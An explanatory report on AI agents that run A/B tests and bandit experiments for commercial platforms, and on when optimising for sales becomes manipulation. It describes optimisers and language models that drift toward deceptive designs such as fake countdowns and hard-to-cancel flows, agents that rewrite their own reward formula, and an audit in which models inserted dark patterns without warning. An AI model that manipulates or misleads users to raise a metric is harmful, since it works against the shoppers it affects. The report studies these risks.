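# AI agents that run conversion experiments and learn to manipulate people

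## Online experiments, business metrics and what counts as manipulation

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two or more versions of a web page, message, advert or rule for ordering a feed, and compares the results. Each version is called a variant. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

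Usually the company keeps the variant that earns more, designs another and tests again. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have begun to take over this work. *A/B Agent* (2026) and *AgentX* (2026) describe agents that tune commercial platforms through live tests. The concern is that a page can sell more because it explains the product better or because it misleads or pressures the buyer, and the sales figure does not show which. Whether an agent that tries to raise this figure will manipulate people depends partly on what the figure measures and partly on what counts as manipulation.

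### From random assignment to a decision

Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new checkout page sells more than the old one. Its software sends each visitor at random to the old page (A) or the new one (B), records who buys, and compares the two groups after a period the shop chose in advance. The conversion rate is the share of visitors who take the action the business wants, which here is buying.

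Random assignment puts hurried and patient visitors, rich and poor ones, into both groups in about the same proportions. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) gives the standard reasoning that, once everything else balances, only the change to the page and random noise can explain a difference between the groups. A returning visitor must also see the same version of the page as before, and her group in one test must not predict her group in another. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that meets both conditions for services that receive hundreds of thousands of requests a second.

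Say that 10,000 visitors see each page. Page A brings 500 purchases and page B brings 570, so the conversion rates are 5.0% and 5.7%. Could chance alone produce that gap? To find out, the analyst supposes that the two pages are equally good and pools the data: 1,070 purchases from 20,000 visitors, or 5.35%. Even if that were the true rate for both pages, the gap between two groups of 10,000 would vary from one test to the next. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

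√(0.0535 × 0.9465 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.0032

and dividing the observed gap by it gives

z = (0.057 − 0.050) / 0.0032 ≈ 2.2.

If the two pages were equally good, a gap of at least 2.2 standard errors in either direction would appear about three times in a hundred, which gives a p-value of 0.03. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a real difference, so the shop switches to page B. The size of the gain is much less certain than its existence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

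So the shop has good evidence that page B caused more purchases, but no evidence about why. Page B may have removed a doubt by stating the delivery date, or it may have displayed a clock counting down to the end of a discount that never ends. Either design could produce the same 570 purchases, the same z and the same p. The data also don't record whether the additional buyers were glad of their purchases a month later. Nobody can identify those buyers, because the test compares groups and doesn't show which of the 570 would have bought anyway.

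### Bandits

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending half its traffic to the losing page until the test ends. A bandit algorithm sends more users to the better-performing variants while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and from the gambler who must work out which of several machines pays best while playing them. One common method, Thompson sampling, is named after William R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933.

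1. For each page the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the page's true conversion rate. Before any data arrive, it treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s purchases and f visits without a purchase, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), a hump near the observed rate that narrows as visits accumulate.
2. When a visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one random value from each page's distribution.
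3. It shows the visitor the page with the higher draw.
4. It records whether the visitor bought, updates that page's distribution, and waits for the next visitor.

Early on the humps are wide and overlap, so both pages get a substantial share of traffic. If each page has had 1,000 visitors, with 50 purchases on A and 57 on B, the draw for B will beat the draw for A about 75% of the time, so about 75% of the next visitors will see B. With 10,000 visitors each, and 500 purchases on A and 570 on B, B's share of traffic rises to about 99%.

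A bandit algorithm shows fewer visitors the page that sells less, which benefits them if that page was also worse for them. But it also removes the step in an A/B test where somebody normally reads the result and decides what to do about it. The bandit shifts traffic with each purchase, so if a false countdown clock increases sales, most visitors will see it before anyone has asked why sales rose.

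### Target metrics, guardrails and stand-ins

The target metric is the number the company hopes to raise with an experiment. A guardrail metric is a number that must not get worse while the target rises, such as refunds or complaints. Suppose 25 of page A's 500 buyers return their goods and 100 of page B's 570 buyers do. Page B has the higher conversion rate but leaves the shop with 470 lasting sales, compared with 475 for page A. A guardrail on refunds would catch this if the company set one and waited for the returns to come in.

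Business metrics and guardrail metrics sometimes move in opposite directions. In one reported run of *A/B Agent*, the first strategy raised the value of goods sold by 1.1% while guardrail metrics fell by 0.4% on average, though the fifth strategy improved both. In *AgentX*, a strategy that breaches a guardrail goes to human review, where it can still be approved for launch if its gain is large enough.

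Companies mostly want customers who will still be there next year. The participants in a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues report all agreed that platforms care most about such long-term outcomes but cannot feasibly measure them in ordinary experiments, which last from three days to three months. A company therefore picks a proxy metric, an early measure that it expects to move with the long-term outcome. For example, a week of clicks and return visits might stand in for the number of people still active after six months. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) connects the danger of relying on a proxy to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The stock example is clickbait, which increases clicks but reduces satisfaction.

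By the industry's own account, short-term metrics rarely lead to the wrong decision. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But several of the exceptions they list are close to the subject of this report. Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month that group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into rewording their queries and then gradually came back less often.

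The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation because it compares a business outcome at two weeks with one at two months, and manipulation does not have to hurt the business at either date. For example, a subscriber who cannot find the cancel button would look like a loyal customer on both dates.

### Hidden influence and its critics

Philosophers have long disagreed about what manipulation is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which gives the most influential account in writing about technology, defines it as hidden influence. On this account, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden when the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was influencing them.

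Unlike persuasion and coercion, manipulation is hidden from the person it influences. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can examine, and coercion removes every reasonable option but one. Deception is one way to manipulate, since a false belief steers a person without their noticing, but a manipulator can also exploit guilt, desire or a known bias without lying. Some nudges, which are small changes to the setting of a choice, are manipulative and others are not. Susser and colleagues say nutrition labels are not manipulative because they help people think, but find it plausible that putting healthy food at eye level is. They add that this placement might still be justified.

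Several writers deny that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that it is sometimes overt. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, hold that a person can know about an influence, understand how it works, and still be manipulated by it. They look instead to meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a man may enjoy a certain sort of film and wish that he did not. A system that strengthens this taste has changed him in an unwelcome way, whether or not he noticed. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and that a person who sees through it can weigh it like any other consideration. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness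 as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a newer definition with an added condition. An AI system manipulates a user when it covertly steers them towards an objective that is also hidden from them. This definition fits a chatbot that appears to give neutral advice, but it fits a shop poorly because everyone knows that a shop is trying to sell things.

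### Can an optimiser without intentions manipulate?

If manipulation must be intentional, a bandit algorithm would seem, by definition, not to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the concept into four parts that can be checked one at a time.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward. An optimiser that scores itself by purchases therefore has an incentive for every behaviour that increases them. This is a weak criterion, because the system may never discover the behaviour. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want. This criterion is also easy to meet, since few shoppers know that they are in an experiment, let alone why their page looks the way it does. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss,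 an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. A machine can cause such harm without having a mental life. Harm in this sense is hard to measure, because someone has to decide what the person's life would otherwise have been like and which changes count as bad.

Carroll and colleagues define intent functionally. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also report a test that Ashton modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. By this test, a bandit running Thompson sampling intends the sale in a weak but defensible sense. It could have shown the other page, it records the purchase, its distributions amount to a forecast, and it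 maximises purchases. It does not intend to deceive, because nothing in it represents the clock as false or the buyer as hurried. An agent built on a language model would meet a much more demanding standard of intent if it wrote in its plan that a deadline would keep buyers from comparing prices.

If a definition of manipulation drops intent altogether, it also covers accidents. A system that tries pages at random would count as a manipulator the first time it happened to show a bad one, and Carroll and colleagues find that too lax. This objection is much weaker in an experiment loop, where a system repeatedly proposes variants, tests them on users and uses the results to propose more. The system may first show a false countdown clock by accident, but by the ten-thousandth time it is showing the clock because earlier showings increased sales.

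Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also defines manipulation without requiring intention, but in a different way. On his "indifference view", influence is manipulative when it serves a goal and the means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. A system that selects pages purely on sales always meets this definition, whatever its designers intended. The view is attractive because it covers such systems, but under it an honest delivery date would also be manipulative if an optimiser chose it because it sells. Klenk grants that drawing the category too broadly remains a problem.

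For systems of this kind, a definition between these positions is more useful, one that treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's own judgement because it is hidden or exploits a weakness. Whether manipulation has occurred then depends on the page and the person looking at it, so we can decide that without first working out what goes on inside the optimiser.

### Dark patterns and three test cases

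A dark pattern, also called a deceptive design, is an interface design that gets users to act against their own interest by misleading, pressuring or obstructing them. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010. Definitions of dark patterns also differ on whether intention matters. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) uses intention to distinguish deceptive patterns from bad design, while *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that applies regardless of what the designer intended. The disagreement matters more when an optimiser chooses the design instead of a person, because a definition that requires intention would then classify a page that tricks users as merely bad design if nobody meant it to trick them, even if it increased sales.

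Gray and colleagues compared 262 patterns from academic and regulatory lists and arranged them under five strategies:

- Sneaking hides or delays information that would have led the user to act differently. A shop adds an item to the basket that the customer never chose.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. A service makes it difficult or impossible to delete an account.
- Interface interference favours some choices over others through the layout. The page preselects the more expensive version of a product.
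- Forced action demands something extra before the user can continue. A shop makes customers believe they must register before they can buy.
- Social engineering plays on biases and social norms. The button for declining an offer reads "No, I prefer to pay full price".

We can measure how these designs affect purchases, but whether a given page belongs on the list depends on how we define the terms. Three cases show where the definitions work and where they are hard to apply.

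A shop might display a notice that reads "only three left" when it has exactly three left. Gray and colleagues count a low-stock message as a dark pattern only if it is misleading or false, so this one does not qualify. Nor is it manipulative on the hidden-influence account, since scarcity is a reason that the buyer can see and weigh. The verdict could change if the shop expects two hundred more tomorrow, because a true statement can still mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. On Klenk's view, the notice may be manipulative even when no new stock is coming, if an optimiser picked it only because it sells. That seems too strict, because the buyer has learned something true that bears on her decision, and it is hard to say what she has lost.

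An invented countdown is an easy case of manipulation. The clock runs from ten minutes to zero and starts again when the visitor reloads the page. It creates a false belief and rushes the visitor into deciding with less thought. Gray and colleagues list timers that are fake, disappear or reset. The visitor can see the clock but not that nothing happens when it reaches zero. The only hard question is who did the manipulating if a bandit algorithm picked the clock from twenty variants. A person who designed the clock is the obvious candidate, but if a language model designed it, there may be no manipulator under an account that requires human intention.

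The cancellation page is harder to classify. A subscriber who joined with one click must go through six steps to leave. "Hidden influence" describes this badly, because nothing she is told is false and she sees each step as she reaches it. "Coercion" is no better, because she can still leave. Gray and colleagues' category of obstruction easily covers the design, either as added steps, meaning more than the technology requires, or as a "roach motel", which is easy to enter and hard to leave. A defender of the hidden-influence account can partly rescue it by pointing out that the customer did not know at sign-up what leaving would involve. But a subscriber who has always known that the steps exist to wear her down may still give up at the fourth. This is about the best objection to requiring secrecy for manipulation, and the reason for including influence that exploits a weakness, here limited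 patience. Some steps may be justified, such as one that confirms the customer's identity or states when access will end.

### Requested and instrumental manipulation

If a manager tells an agent to put a false countdown on the checkout page, that is requested manipulation, and the agent is a tool, as a copywriter might be. Instrumental manipulation is manipulation that nobody asked for and that arises because it raises the target metric. For example, a manager asks only for a higher conversion rate, the agent proposes twenty pages, and the one with a false countdown converts best.

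The instructions in the second story can look ordinary. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a list of common business goals, such as maximising the conversion rate and minimising abandoned baskets, without asking for deception. The share of shop components containing a deceptive design was 15.8 percentage points higher than with a neutral prompt. Manipulation can also arise when none of the initial proposals is deceptive. If a loop repeatedly tests many wordings of a true stock notice and keeps the one that sells best, the wording may drift towards whatever buyers most readily misread.

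Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so. They need only intend an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company comes close to fitting that description if it sets an agent a sales target, knows that such targets tend to produce manipulation, and does not look at the pages that win the experiments, even if its instructions never mentioned countdowns.

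## How an AI agent runs the experiment loop

In each round of an experiment loop, someone proposes a change, builds it, screens it before users see it, assigns traffic to it and reads the result, which shapes the next proposal. Eventually a variant ships, meaning that all users get it. People used to do nearly all of this, using software to split the traffic and do the arithmetic.

Four systems show how much of the work software now does. Ascend is a commercial tool that has redesigned web pages since 2016. Google built a system of agents that rewrites YouTube's recommendation model. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, built an agent that tunes its shopping recommendations. ExperiGen is a research system, and a consumer brand tested one of its ideas on a live site.

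### A search over a fixed menu

Ascend is the oldest of the four and contains no language model. A web designer lists the page elements that may change, such as the headline, the background image or the colour of a button, and the values each may take. Software then searches the combinations by imitating evolution. *Ascend by Evolv* (Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues) describes the procedure.

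The software represents each page as a genome, a string that records the value of every element. Each page in the first generation is a copy of the existing page with one element changed, so that few visitors see a really bad page. After each candidate gets about 2,000 visits, the software estimates the probability that it beats the existing page, then keeps the better half of the candidates. It makes each page in the next generation by combining values from two surviving pages and occasionally changing one value at random.

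After two thousand visits at a conversion rate of 5.6%, the standard error is about half a percentage point, which is too large to pick a winner. The search can still work despite errors on single pages, because good values survive more often than bad ones and accumulate over the generations.

In autumn 2016, a media site that connects people with online education programmes used Ascend on its search widget, the box where visitors look for a programme. The site's designers had already worked on the page with ordinary testing tools, and it converted 5.61% of visitors. They chose nine elements to vary, with two to nine values each, which makes 381,024 possible pages. Ascend tested 111 of them in four generations, over 60 days and 599,008 user interactions. The best had an estimated conversion rate of 8.22%. Because the highest score in such a search tends to be partly luck, the top three pages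 then went through a separate A/B test against the original. The same page did best, with a conversion rate 43.5% higher than the original's.

The designers nicknamed Ascend "the ugly widget generator". The winning pages set the widget against a bright background, gave it a white button with black text, and replaced the label "Request Info" with "Get Started" or "Find my Program". Miikkulainen and colleagues write that the search created "a sense of urgency that is missing from the control design", which they present as a design principle that human designers may overlook.

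On most definitions, the page was probably not manipulative. It created urgency through colour and wording, and nothing in the account suggests that it announced a deadline or a shortage, so it planted no false belief of that kind. Layouts that favour one choice over another can count as dark patterns, but it is hard to object to a prominent search box on a page meant to help people find a course. On Klenk's indifference view, however, the page was manipulative, since the search process kept these colours only because they converted.

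The button label is more suspect than the colours because "Request Info" describes what a visitor is asking for and "Get Started" is vaguer. If the next step was to give her phone number to recruiters, the new label hid something she might have cared about. The conversion rate doesn't show whether visitors were misled in this way.

The main safeguard in this case was the menu. Ascend could not have shown a false countdown unless a designer had put one on the menu. If a designer had, and the countdown raised conversions, Ascend would have spread it just as it spread the bright backgrounds. Miikkulainen and colleagues see the designers' restraint mainly as an obstacle. They think designers put too few elements on the menu and stop the search too early.

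### Proposals from language models

A language model can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. At Kuaishou, a person submits a request that names the goal and the constraints, and the agent drafts a strategy, which is a change to how the platform selects and orders what shoppers see. *A/B Agent* describes an "experience tree" that sorts the company's past experiments by business domain, scenario, stage of recommendation and objective. Each leaf records what an experiment changed, the settings it used, how the metrics moved and what risks came up. The agent retrieves the leaves that best match the request and uses them to write a new strategy with specific parameter values. When the researchers removed the past experiments, the strategies' scores from an automated judge fell by about a fifth.

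*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that works in free text and pairs two language-model agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis about what drives an outcome. The Experimenter writes code to test it on existing data, controls for other explanations, and returns a p-value and an effect size. The Generator then refines the hypothesis or drops it.

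For the consumer brand, the agents analysed records of sign-up forms on commercial web pages. They first found that visitors saw forms at the bottom of a page in only 0.8% of sessions, compared with 6.7% for forms near the top. They then found that centred forms did better than off-centre ones at the same height. Finally, they found that centred forms with a soft shadow had a sign-up rate of 1.08%, compared with 0.28% for the rest, and that the advantage remained after they controlled for page type and date. The brand tested this last hypothesis on its live site.

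A centred form with a shadow is a largely harmless winning design, since it seems to work by getting noticed. But the same method, run on an archive of headline tests, found that headlines do better when they hint at a secret and give only part of the information, a technique known as the curiosity gap. The Experimenter tests both claims only for the strength of the statistical evidence and doesn't consider the reader's interests.

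*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two Google agents that write code and work in separate loops, both built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the fast loop, an offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to YouTube's recommendation model, train the altered versions on recent data and score them without showing them to users. In the slow loop, an online agent runs once a day and decides which versions go to live users. An experiment journal connects the two loops by recording every configuration tried so far, its offline score and the result of any live test.

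Engineers give the offline agent an initial research idea. The agent then works under one of three personas, each a prompt that confines it to one part of the model. It works on the training algorithm under the first persona, works on the structure of the neural network under the second, and rewrites the reward under the third.

### Rewriting the reward

A recommendation model of this kind learns by pursuing a reward, a number that the company computes from what users do. YouTube has around a hundred signals to choose from, including watch time, survey answers and whether people come back. Wang and colleagues set out the problem on two levels. Write Φ for everything that the agents may change, including the formula for the reward. On the lower level, ordinary training finds the model weights θ*(Φ) that fit this reward best. On the upper level, the agents look for

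Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

M stands for the "north star" metrics, the live results that the company ultimately cares about, and G stands for limits on the system, such as the cost of training. The agents receive M as a list of metrics in order of importance, but they can redefine the objective that the recommendation model is trained on.

The reward persona first queries the logs of user behaviour. It might find that people watch shared videos for longer, and then write a new reward formula based on that finding. It compares formulas using a substitute measure, such as how closely the model's predictions match the occasions when people watched for a long time. It cannot rank them by how well the model fits them, because a new formula changes what a good fit means. Clicks alone are easier to predict than a mixture of clicks and satisfaction, so a reward based only on clicks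 would always look better.

The winning formula multiplied the old reward by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In live tests it raised YouTube's main overall metric by 0.05% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. Gains on a mature platform are usually small. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' improvements with every launch on the same part of the site over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements outperformed 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand, judged by the overall metric.

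Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the agent's role when they write that it can "redefine the business logic of success", because the north star metrics stay the same. But an engineer writing the reward formula by hand would normally have to make judgements about users, such as whether an hour of watching at three in the morning should count in full. A persona that scores formulas by how well they predict long watches can do this without addressing that question. Wang and colleagues describe the ultimate aim as long-term user satisfaction, but they report results only for a "YouTube-level" and a "surface-level" metric, so outsiders cannot tell how closely either one tracks satisfaction.

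An agent with more freedom does not necessarily have more ways to manipulate people. YouTube's agents can alter the reward, but they cannot write to users and can influence them only through the choice of videos. An agent that writes the text of a shop page may be unable to change its objective, but it could still invent a deadline. Kuaishou's agent can promote more expensive goods or make cheaper ones harder to find. Ascend could do none of these things without a designer's help, although a combination of harmless elements might still mislead users in a way that no designer foresaw.

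### Screening before real users see the change

At Kuaishou, five judging agents grade each draft strategy for correctness, strength of evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. The system rejects drafts that contradict past evidence or break critical constraints, then live-tests the feasible draft with the highest overall score. When an outside language model scored strategies on the same scales, its overall scores correlated with live results at 0.67. None of the five criteria covers whether a strategy misleads shoppers or works against them, since "correctness" means that the strategy is technically sound and fits the scenario.

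On YouTube, the offline agent scores candidates for a first screening. The online agent then ranks the candidates and sends the best ones to live users. Its guardrails are instructions in its prompt to maintain safety by, for example, keeping a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. The agent can only predict whether a candidate that has never run live will stay within this limit. A mistaken prediction shows up in the live data, after some users have already had the new version.

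Language models can also screen two versions of a page by playing customers, browsing both and indicating which does better before real visitors see them. Live tests can be slow for small shops because they need many visitors. A shop with 200 visitors a day would need a hundred days to show each of two pages to 10,000 visitors. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a trial on Amazon's website in which some simulated shoppers had the usual panel of search filters and others had a shorter one. It explicitly presents the method as a complement to tests on real users, not a replacement.

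*SimGym* (2026) argues, against earlier work, that an agent can browse like a shopper without predicting how shoppers will react to a change, and it sets out to make that prediction. Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, builds its simulated customers from the records of each merchant's real ones. It reports that they accurately predict the direction and relative size of past changes in how often people put goods in their baskets. Shopify is reporting on its own product, though, and shoppers often abandon their baskets. It offers the tool to all eligible merchants as a research preview, and after each simulation the tool recommends one of two shop designs.

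*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports a weaker result from public data. It uses 417 headline tests that the site Upworthy ran on its readers between 2013 and 2015, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Among real readers, a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers. The model got the direction right but predicted a drop of only 0.045 percentage points, 39% of the human effect. When the researchers used human clicks to correct the predictions, the best estimates rose to between 62% and 68% of the human effect, and chance could explain the remaining gap.

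The 39% may not carry over to other tools, because a stronger model might do better and guessing a click rate from a headline is cruder than walking through a shop. The correction relies on an assumption of more general interest, which Persson and colleagues call surrogacy. It holds if, once we know what kind of person someone is and how her simulated counterpart responded, knowing which version she saw does not improve our prediction of what she will do.

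Surrogacy is likely to fail on manipulative designs. Simulated shoppers are under no real time pressure, so the simulation could miss the effect of a false countdown altogether. Conversely, if a company has tuned its simulated customers to match real ones who bought under countdowns, they may reproduce those purchases, leading the tool to recommend the countdown before any real person has seen the page. Unless someone programs simulated shoppers to return goods and complain to customer service, the usual guardrail metrics will have no data.

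### Live traffic and the next round

Once a variant is live, software also does most of the monitoring. YouTube's online agent assigns traffic to the chosen variants, collects the metrics, records them in the journal and ends experiments that have dropped in its ranking. The next day's proposals start from that record. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven set-ups, the agent without any history performed worst. They also found that it started making trivial adjustments, such as changing a learning rate from 0.10 to 0.11, unless the prompt told it to explore and innovate.

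Kuaishou's agent keeps its live results in a second tree, the experiment tree. Each node is a version that it has tested, and each child is a modification of its parent. A comparison of child and parent shows what the modification did, while a comparison of siblings shows which of several settings did best. If a branch is promising, the agent adjusts the parameters further. If the branch stalls or does badly, the agent goes back to the experience tree for a different idea. To compare nodes it gives each one a utility:

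U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum runs over the target metrics and the second over the guardrails. Each Δ is a measured change multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent trusts the measurement. The weights w reflect each metric's importance, and λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. Utility falls when a guardrail worsens but does not rise when one improves.

The agent's first strategy, for example, raised the value of goods sold by 1.12%, while three of the four guardrails fell, by 1.67 percentage points in total. Suppose that all the weights are 1 and that the agent treats every number as fully reliable. With λ = 1, the utility is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55, so the strategy scores worse than doing nothing, but with λ = 0.5 it is 1.12 − 0.83 = 0.29, which is better than doing nothing. Under this penalty, a large enough rise in sales will therefore outweigh any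 fall in a guardrail.

The trust factor makes the formula treat an uncertain harm as a small one. Most of the guardrail loss came from live-stream sales, which fell by 1.2%, with a confidence interval from −2.6% to +0.1%. If the agent sets the trust factor to one half, it counts this as a fall of 0.6%, although the data are compatible with a fall of more than 2%. The formula is therefore poorly suited to manipulation, whose harms to users tend to be slow and hard to measure.

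A harm that no guardrail measures carries no penalty. The four guardrails in this test were watch time, live-stream sales, platform-wide sales, and platform-wide orders. The company wants more of all four, and none of them measures complaints or regret.

The agent tried five strategies in eight days, each on 10% of the platform's traffic against a control group of the same size. The fifth raised the value of goods sold by 4.829%, with a confidence interval from 2.4% to 7.3%. Human experts had spent 14 days and ten rounds on the same task and reached 2.679%, with an interval from −0.2% to 5.6%. The agent was clearly faster and may have done better, but the two intervals overlap a good deal. All four guardrails rose slightly under the fifth strategy, but each of their intervals includes zero, so the test showed neither damage nor improvement. Orders rose by only about 1%, which could also be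 chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from people spending more per order. They may have found things they liked better, or the feed may have steered them towards more expensive ones.

The consumer brand tested ExperiGen's hypothesis in a single live experiment, splitting its traffic evenly between its existing page and one with a centred, softly shadowed form. The new page brought in about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%. An increase that large would be very surprising from a change of wording, but it is more plausible here if most visitors had never noticed the old form.

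### Who decides to ship

The table sets out who makes the decision at each stage.

| Stage | Ascend | YouTube's system | Kuaishou's agent | ExperiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Designers write the menu; software combines | Engineers give a starting idea; agent writes changes | People state the goal; agent writes the strategy | Agents |
| Build | Software | Agents | Agent | Researchers and brand |
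| Screen | Designers, through the menu | Agents | Agents judge merit; people can block system risks | Agents, on past data |
| Assign traffic | Software | Online agent | 10% of traffic in each round | Researchers and brand |
| Read results and propose again | Software | Agents | Agent | Researchers; one live round |
| Ship | Customer | Engineers review the metrics | Agent judges the benefit | Brand |
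| What the system may change | Combinations from a fixed menu | Model code and the reward | Ranking strategies and parameters | Hypotheses in free text |

At Kuaishou, human experts check for system-level risks and can stop a strategy on those grounds, but they do not modify it or intervene in judging its benefits. This makes sense for preventing crashes and overloads, but a strategy that sold more by misleading shoppers would probably get through, because it would not put the system at risk and the harm would appear in the metrics as a benefit.

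There seems to be no published survey of how many companies let an agent run the entire loop. Judging by the systems that companies have described, changes still rarely go from idea to full release without human involvement in late 2026. In *AgentX*, another Kuaishou system, the agent sets up the A/B test but has to wait for a person to name the experiment, and it begins a gradual rollout only with explicit authorisation. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that handle the work from reading the evidence to training finished candidates. Engineers then choose which candidates to test on users, and people decide on full release in a launch review. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand for an experiment agent at Meta was mostly for fetching results.

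Companies have reasons to make their systems sound more independent than they are, so it helps to check which stages "autonomous" covers. In their summary, Wang and colleagues describe models that "autonomously generate, train, and deploy" changes, but engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end. In *EvoRec*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list "human-free operation" among the aims of the system they built at Alibaba. Its agents revised a recommendation model over 50 rounds using stored data. Live users saw only the finished version, in one seven-day test that raised advertising revenue by 1.85%.

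These accounts all come from large companies with engineers available for review. A small shop that connects an off-the-shelf agent to its website may have no review step, and it is unlikely to publish a paper about it. At large companies, the problem is the number of experiments. YouTube's agents run roughly a hundred a week, compared with about one to ten under the manual process, and the language model cost only around $20,000 over six months. Reviewers with that many results have little time to look beyond the metrics, and *AutoLR* already lists automating live tests and rollout as its long-term goal.

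## What language models propose when told to raise sales

Unlike Ascend, a language model isn't limited to a fixed menu, so it matters how often it proposes something manipulative before any customer has clicked on anything.

In an early study by Krauß and colleagues (2025), summarised by Chen and colleagues, 20 participants used ChatGPT to generate product overviews or checkout pages for online shops. When asked to make purchases or newsletter sign-ups more likely, the underlying model, GPT-4, put at least one dark pattern into every site and gave no warning about them. The study showed that the problem existed, but with one model and 20 participants, it gave little evidence of how common the problem was or what caused it.

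### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Chen and colleagues' own, much larger audit covered 15 parts of a typical online shop, including the search panel, the basket, the banner of current deals and the form for cancelling a membership. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 each built every part under three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. The neutral version did not mention anyone's interests, the business version listed nine commercial goals, and the user version listed seven usability goals, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks. Six attempts at each combination produced 1,080 components (15 × 4 × 3 × 6).

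Four annotators with backgrounds in interaction design checked the components against Gray and colleagues' list of dark patterns. They often disagreed at first, so they tightened several definitions. After that, their agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A pattern counted only if at least two annotators found it in the same component.

By this count, 603 components (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design, and 30.6% contained two or more. The neutral prompt did not mention sales, yet 52.5% of the components produced under it contained a deceptive design. That share rose to 68.3% under the business prompt and fell to 46.7% under the user prompt. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise of 15.8 percentage points, but it could explain the fall of 5.8 points (p = 0.12).

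Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also powers YouTube's agents, had the highest rate at 60.7%, followed by Grok 3 Beta at 60.4%, GPT-4.1 at 55.9% and DeepSeek-V3 at 46.3%. The only statistically significant differences were between DeepSeek and the top two models. Chen and colleagues point out that the two models with the highest rates were the ones built for reasoning, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

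The differences between components were far larger. All 72 deal banners contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, 81.9% of cancellation forms and 81.9% of account-creation forms, compared with 6.9% of order-tracking components and 5.6% of search panels. Deceptive designs were more common where a shop wants something from the customer, such as money, personal data or another month's subscription, than in components like order tracking, where it gains little from confusing people.

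### How much of the 55.8% is deception?

The annotators used broad criteria. The most common finding, with 226 of 1,061 instances, was what Chen and colleagues call colour psychology, typically a bright red or green button meant to encourage a click. Ascend's winning search widget, which had a white button on a bright background, might well have counted too. Another 114 instances involved missing information. Many of these were sign-up forms that collected an email address without linking to a privacy policy. That is a real fault, but a working site might put the link at the foot of the page, outside the component.

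A stricter count that left out these two categories would put the rate somewhere between 27.5% and 55.8%. Together they make up 340 instances, about a third of the total. Of the 603 deceptive components, 273 had a single instance and 330 had more. The rate would stay at 55.8% if every affected component also had an instance from another category. It would fall the most if the 340 instances included the only instance in each of the 273 single-instance components and both instances in 33 others. That would leave 297 deceptive components, or 27.5%.

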